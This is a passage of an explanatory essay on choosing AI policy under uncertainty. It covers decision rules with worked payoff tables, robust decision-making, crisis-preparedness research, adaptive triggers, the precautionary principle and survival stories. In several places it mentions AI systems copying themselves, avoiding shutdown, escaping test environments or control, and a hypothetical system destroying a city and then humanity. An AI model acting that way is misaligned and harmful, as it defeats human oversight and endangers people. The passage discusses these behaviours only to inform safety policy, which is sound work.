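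The claim also depends on how people divide the question. Once superintelligence exists, the main survival stories left are alignment and oversight. To be 90% sure that both will fail, someone has to give each at most about a 5% chance of succeeding (0.95² ≈ 0.90). Giving each 10% lowers the probability of destruction to 81%, and adding any survival stories missing from the list lowers it further.

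Evidence against the claim is hard to specify, because Yudkowsky and Soares think good behaviour from weaker systems is weak evidence about superintelligence. They could still name a result that would lower their credence, such as researchers reading a model's goals from its internal workings, correctly predicting its behaviour in situations very unlike its training, and repeating this over several generations of models. If no result before superintelligence could lower their credence, nobody could correct it in time to matter. The arguments for the claim support a serious risk, but they do not meet the standard for near-certainty.

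The sceptics' claim that existential catastrophe by 2100 has only a 0.12% chance has a better structure, because slow progress, an effective government response, or the difficulty of disempowering people everywhere might each be enough to prevent catastrophe. But these are not fully independent, since very rapid progress would give governments less time to respond and might produce systems that people find harder to resist.

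The claim does worse when judged by past predictions, since superforecasters have underestimated the pace of AI. It also looks less stable when the period is divided differently. The same sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects on humanity within a thousand years. If the yearly risk were constant, that would imply about a 2.7% chance by 2100. To reconcile the 30% with their forecast for 2100, the sceptics have to believe that most of the 30% consists of outcomes milder than existential catastrophe, or that nearly all the danger comes after 2100.

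The sceptics helped to name observations that would change their minds, such as a finding before 2030, by METR or a similar group, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They made their estimate before AI sped up AI research as noticeably as it does now. Anyone who gives 0.12% today has to explain why almost all the danger still lies in the next century despite that acceleration.

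## Choosing actions when the weights are not settled

If nobody can justify near-certainty of either catastrophe or safety, governments and companies have to choose policies while the weights are still in dispute. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, and these can lead to different policies even when everyone agrees on what each policy would achieve in each future.

Suppose a government can leave AI development unrestricted, allow it under conditions such as outside safety tests and inspections, or join a worldwide halt to the training of stronger models. The table gives invented payoffs, with higher numbers for better results.

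| | Conflict | Coexistence | Cooperation | Limited AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unrestricted development** | 0 | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| **Development under conditions** | 40 | 65 | 80 | 55 |
| **Halt** | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Under a halt, companies keep using the systems they already have, so conflict can still happen, but it does less damage. The downside of a halt is largest in the cooperative future, where people give up much of what AI could have offered them.

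### Three rules, three answers

**Maximin** means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst payoffs are 0 for unrestricted development, 40 for conditions and 50 for a halt, so a government following this rule should choose the halt. The government doesn't need any probabilities, only a complete list of futures and a ranking of the outcomes.

The economist John Harsanyi objected in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that anyone who followed maximin could never cross a street, since a car might hit them. In the table, the government would still choose the halt if unrestricted development were worth 10,000 in the cooperative future. The choice also depends on which futures the government lists. If it added one in which a secret military project breaks the halt, with payoffs of 40, 45 and 30 for the three options, the halt's worst case would be 30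 and maximin would favour conditions.

**Minimax regret** means choosing the option whose largest regret across all futures is smallest. An option's regret in a given future is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available there. In the cooperative future, for example, the halt yields 50 and unrestricted development yields 100, so the halt has a regret of 50.

| | Conflict | Coexistence | Cooperation | Limited AI | Greatest regret |
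|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unrestricted development** | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| **Development under conditions** | 20 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| **Halt** | 0 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 50 |

The government should now choose conditions, which are never the best option but always close to it. This rule also works without probabilities, but it assumes that a 20-point gap matters equally in every future.

The standard objection is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option the rule selects. Suppose someone proposes subsidising an all-out race, with payoffs of −50, 20, 150 and 10. The race has a regret of 110 in conflict, so the rule rejects it. But adding it raises the best payoff in the cooperative future to 150, which increases the greatest regret for conditions to 70 and leaves it at 60 for unrestricted development. Under the rule, the government should therefore switch from conditions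 to unrestricted development, even though none of the original payoffs has changed.

An action's **expected value** is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its future. Let p be the probability of conflict, and suppose the other three futures are equally likely. If conflict doesn't happen, unrestricted development yields 76.7 on average, conditions yield 66.7 and the halt yields 50.

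- Unrestricted development gains 10 over conditions without conflict and loses 40 with it. The two are equal when 10(1 − p) = 40p, which gives p = 20%.
- Conditions gain 16.7 over a halt without conflict and lose 20 with it. The two are equal when 16.7(1 − p) = 20p, which gives p ≈ 45%.

The government should therefore choose unrestricted development below 20%, conditions between 20% and about 45%, and the halt above that.

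People who object to this rule say that it requires probabilities nobody can justify, and the choice of policy depends heavily on those probabilities. At a 25% chance of conflict, imposing conditions does best if the other futures are equally likely. If the remaining 75% all goes to cooperation, unrestricted development does best, and if it all goes to limited AI, the halt does. Two governments could therefore agree about the danger of conflict and still have good reasons to choose opposite policies.

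All these calculations also leave out the policy's effect on how likely each scenario is. Suppose instead that conflict has a 25% chance under unrestricted development but only a 10% chance under conditions. Unrestricted development is then worth 57.5 and conditions 64. If conflict had a 10% chance under both, unrestricted development would be worth 69, more than conditions.

### Which side of a threshold

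The payoff of 0 for unrestricted development in conflict represents a fairly limited disaster. Suppose the government replaces it with −900 because such a conflict could end in extinction. Since conflict need not end in catastrophe, −900 could be an average of possible payoffs, such as 0 and −1,800 with equal probability.

Unrestricted development now has a payoff 940 lower than conditions if there is conflict, and still only 10 higher otherwise. The probability of conflict above which conditions are the better choice therefore falls from 20% to about 1% (10 ÷ 950). This is a numerical example of Price's argument that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities. The threshold between conditions and the halt stays at about 45% because neither of their payoffs has changed.

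Someone who gives conflict a 2% chance and someone who gives it a 40% chance should both choose conditions, because that is the best choice whenever the probability is between 1% and 45%. More research on the probability would help them choose only if it could move one of their estimates outside that range.

This agreement depends on how well the conditions work. The table gives them a payoff of 40 in conflict, which assumes that tests and inspections prevent nearly all the extra damage. If they prevented less than half of it, for a payoff of −500, conditions would be the best choice only when the probability of conflict was between about 2.4% and 2.9%. Unrestricted development would be better below that range, and the halt would be better above it. People who support conditions as a sensible compromise therefore need evidence that the conditions would work against dangerous systems.

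### When the probability is a range

A person who can't choose a single probability can use a range, which philosophers call an *imprecise credence*. A range can also represent a committee whose members disagree. Suppose the range for conflict is 10% to 30%, the original payoffs apply, and the other futures share the remaining probability equally.

| | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 30% |
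|---|---|---|
| **Unrestricted development** | 69.0 | 53.7 |
| **Development under conditions** | 64.0 | 58.7 |
| **Halt** | 51.0 | 53.0 |

Conditions have a higher expected value than the halt at every probability in the range, so the committee can reject the halt without settling its disagreement. It can't reject either of the remaining two options this way, because each has a higher expected value than the other over part of the range. A cautious committee might choose conditions because their lowest expected value across the range is the highest of the three. This rule resembles maximin, but it ignores probabilities that no member accepts.

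The philosopher Adam Elga argued against imprecise credences in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose someone thinks a claim has between a 10% and an 80% chance of being true. They are offered a bet that loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and then a second bet with the payoffs reversed. Each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in that range, so a cautious person may refuse both, even though taking both would guarantee a $5 gain.

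People who know that both bets are coming can avoid this loss by considering them together. A government often doesn't know which choices it will face next, so it might reject a testing law this year and a liability law next year because each looks doubtful alone, even though the two together would have been worth having.

### Searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

Governments commonly start with a forecast and then plan the best response to it. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country did not plan for a disease like COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that planning from contested forecasts leads either to gridlock, because people can't agree on the assumptions, or to overconfident plans that fail when the future turns out differently.

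*Robust decision-making*, which researchers at RAND developed, reverses the order. Analysts begin with the plans and look for the futures that would defeat them.

1. They list candidate plans and agree with the people affected on what counts as failure.
2. They build a computer simulation that links plans and assumptions to results, and run each plan through hundreds or even millions of combinations of assumptions.
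3. They use statistical methods to find simple descriptions of the cases in which each plan fails.
4. They change the plans to deal with those failures, or invent new ones, and run the simulation again.

At the end of the analysis, decision-makers can see each plan's trade-offs and the conditions under which it would fail. They can then judge whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about, which is easier than estimating probabilities for everything at the start.

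For example, suppose analysts replace the fixed payoff for the conditions plan under conflict with 80 times the share of dangerous systems that inspectors catch, so that a share of 50% gives the 40 in the original table. They count a plan as failing if its regret is above 40. Unrestricted development fails whenever there is conflict, and the halt fails whenever there is cooperation. The conditions plan fails only if there is conflict and inspectors catch fewer than a quarter of dangerous systems.

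The analysts might then add an emergency shutdown system that adds 15 to the plan's value in conflict and subtracts 2 in every other future. The revised plan fails only if inspectors catch fewer than about 6% of dangerous systems. The government still doesn't know how likely conflict is, but it can ask its inspectors whether they expect to catch at least that share.

The Sacramento region in California used the method for its 2016 transport plan, testing its proposals against 10,000 simulated futures with different fuel prices, vehicle efficiency and employment. Its planners had data on how people travel and what makes them change their habits. Nobody has comparable data on how superintelligence would behave, so even a million simulated futures would mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote the program. If a plan failed in 30% of the runs, that would not mean it had a 30% chance of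 failing in reality, because the analysts choose which combinations of assumptions to run.

The method can help with parts of the problem that are easier to simulate, such as the electricity that data centres need or the effect of job losses on tax revenue, even if it can't show whether a superintelligence would seek power. The method also needs many possible plans, because a government that can only accept or reject a single treaty has little to revise.

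### A trial on crisis preparedness

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Isaak Mengesha and four colleagues applied these ideas to government preparations for an AI crisis. They had no simulation, so they used written scenarios and their own judgments about what a government would need in each.

The team covered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, it chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios with different combinations, aiming for variety rather than likelihood. An earlier American exercise shows why variety matters. Of its 15 planning scenarios, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities the government thought it needed.

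The researchers listed 65 government capabilities, each a pairing of an action with a target, such as containing an AI model. For each scenario they asked whether a capability would apply, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A government can then apply whichever rule it prefers:

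- choose capabilities that help in many scenarios and don't backfire
- choose only those that could change the outcome of a crisis
- avoid those that might harm third parties
- choose those that nothing else can replace
- insure against only the worst scenarios

Under most of these rules, coordination capabilities ranked near the top, led by mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If that result holds, a government could start preparing before agreeing on the probabilities or its attitude to risk. It could start inexpensively by deciding in advance which institution leads in each kind of crisis.

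One rule, which counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis with acceptable side effects, gave a very different answer. Coordination often helps but seldom decides the outcome by itself, and mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios. Containing a deployed AI system qualified in 32%, the highest share.

The trial is too small to settle these questions. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and at most two people rated each. It judged that all but one of the 13 would generally need preparation, and that some loss-of-control scenarios would require 12 of them at once. A government that prepared half the listed capabilities might therefore get much less than half the protection.

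Leaving out probabilities does not make the ranking neutral. If every scenario counts equally, adding three more cyberattack scenarios gives cyberattacks more influence. The researchers accept this and point out that explicit weights would bring back the forecasting problem they were trying to avoid. They also found that their scenarios fit the British government's Take-Off future better than Slow Burn, so their results apply more to preparing for rapid progress.

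### Plans that change course

A government can adopt an *adaptive plan* instead of choosing one policy permanently. The plan includes a first step, signposts to watch, and a trigger for changing course. The trigger might be an AI system escaping its test environment twice in a year.

Suppose the probability of conflict is 15%, which gives unrestricted development the highest expected value in the original table. Suppose also that a signpost would appear in 80% of futures with conflict and 10% of those without. If it appears, the probability of conflict rises to about 59%, high enough to justify a halt. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 4%.

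If a halt still yields its full payoffs after the signpost appears, the adaptive plan is worth 70.1 after accounting for false alarms, compared with 65.2 for unrestricted development without a signpost. But if the halt comes too late to prevent most of the damage, and its payoff in the conflict scenario falls from 60 to below about 19, the government would do better not to use this signpost.

Irreversible harm creates a worse problem. If unrestricted development is worth −900 in a conflict that the signpost misses, the adaptive plan is worth only 43.1, even if every halt it triggers comes in time. Development under conditions is worth 62.7 without the signpost and about 64 with it. Adaptation can still help when some harm is sudden or irreversible, but the first step has to be safe enough even if the warning is missed.

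Pausing may not remove the danger immediately. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI that has moved ahead of safety research keeps creating risk while its developer pauses. Suppose a company is one year of full-speed development ahead of safety research, which moves half as fast. The company has to pause for two years for safety research to catch up. If the risk stays at 5% a year until then, the chance of disaster during the pause is nearly 10%. In the model, the leading company can also pause while its rival races to catch up, so a trigger that binds one company may not stop the other.

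Mengesha describes triggers already in use at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose policies require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability. Each trigger mostly concerns one company and one kind of hazard. The triggers don't clearly cover a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself, so companies and governments might have to work out a response during the crisis.

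Triggers that are too easy to reach can cause false alarms, which make people stop trusting the system and put pressure on companies to relax it, while triggers that are too hard to reach can let harm build up. Companies can also change the rules. According to the crisis-preparedness team, Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes any slowdown depend on whether its rivals take measures that others can verify.

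Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would say in advance how they would respond to a set of scenarios. They could put up money that they would lose if they failed to act once the conditions they had set were met. The registry would reveal incompatible plans before a crisis. Companies have reason to resist it because they would bear the costs and give up some freedom, while much of the benefit would go to others.

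### Precaution and risks that build up

Under the *precautionary principle*, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Unlike maximin, it excludes disasters that are too improbable, so decision-makers need at least a rough idea of the odds to apply it. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Vredenburgh argues that what the principle recommends also depends on how many choices people consider together.

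Suppose regulators reject anything that adds at least a 1% chance of catastrophe. Each new AI system adds 0.1%, so they approve it. After 30 such systems, the total risk is about 3%. The regulators would have rejected the 30 systems as a group, but no single approval broke their rule. Because applying the rule to each system and applying it to the whole group lead to different decisions, the regulators can't choose an action that both support.

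Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a serious political problem, but think an ideal decision-maker could deal with it. Approving one system can make later approvals more likely, because people come to depend on AI and find it harder to stop. If approving the first system raises the chance of approval for each of the other 29 from 40% to 90%, it adds about 1.5% to the total risk instead of 0.1%, so it should fail the test. They also point out that the total risk must cross the limit at some point, even if nobody can tell exactly when.

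The first part of the reply is useful to regulators, who can ask what an approval will lead to. The second part is less useful, because a limit does little good if nobody notices when AI crosses it. Regulators could instead limit the total risk and count each new system's risk against that limit, though they would need much better measurements than they have now.

Vredenburgh suggests learning from banking. Banks gradually became more fragile before the 2008 financial crisis, but few failed, so regulators had little warning. Central banks now use stress tests to see whether banks could survive a sudden shock. Governments could similarly test whether hospitals, payment systems and elections would keep working if the AI systems they all relied on failed together. Such tests would be useful even if nobody agreed on how likely such a failure was.

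Precaution can also hide the harms of doing nothing. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational site at the University of Texas, describes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's concern that the precautionary principle draws attention to the losses a new risk brings and away from the benefits people give up. In the payoff table, a government that considers only conflict will choose the halt and may not notice that it loses 50 in the cooperative future. If that loss includes treatments for fatal diseases, the halt itself does serious harm.

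### When help in one future is harm in another

The best action also depends on which survival story is most likely. Cappelen and colleagues recommend a different strategy for each of their four stories.

| Survival story | Strategy |
|---|---|
| **Technical plateau** | Deal with the ordinary harms of AI, such as misinformation and people losing skills |
| **Cultural plateau** | Use accidents to win support for a ban on more powerful AI |
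| **Alignment** | Invest in alignment research, treat AI systems as partners, and perhaps expand into space to reduce competition for resources |
| **Oversight** | Work hard to prevent accidents, and build tools to detect and disable dangerous systems |

The strategies for a cultural plateau and for oversight can conflict. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a powerful AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody feels the need to ban further development. By 2040, companies have built a stronger system that gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed in 2030, governments might have banned the research in time.

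This story does not show that people should let accidents happen. An accident might kill many people without leading to a ban, and the chance that a ban would follow is very hard to estimate. People tend to blame human error or assume engineers can fix the fault. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and no country has responded by banning them. Cappelen and colleagues say explicitly that they do not support causing or allowing accidents, but they want people to be ready to push for a ban if an accident happens.

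That distinction is harder to maintain in discussions of regulation. Governments can require companies to get a licence before releasing a model, or let them release it without one and hold them liable for any damage. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who hope accidents will lead to a ban may have reason to prefer liability, because it is less likely to prevent accidents. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who weakened safety rules for this purpose would be using the victims merely as a means to protect others. Accidents may also come too late to help with risks that build up gradually, because a system can absorb small shocks for a while and then suddenly fail.

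A less troubling approach is to prevent the accident and publicise how close it came to happening. Cappelen and colleagues think a near-accident might be enough to persuade people. The break-ins of 2026 offer some support, since developers paused parts of their training after incidents far less serious than the destruction of a city. But those pauses were temporary and made by individual companies, so they were much more limited than a worldwide ban.

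Faster automation could also make a ban either more or less likely. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that sudden job losses might build support for one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that unrest over automation has usually delayed technology rather than stopped it for good, and that the more an economy depends on AI, the harder it is to remove. They don't know which effect would be stronger. A government that encouraged rapid automation in the hope of a ban could therefore make the ban less likely.
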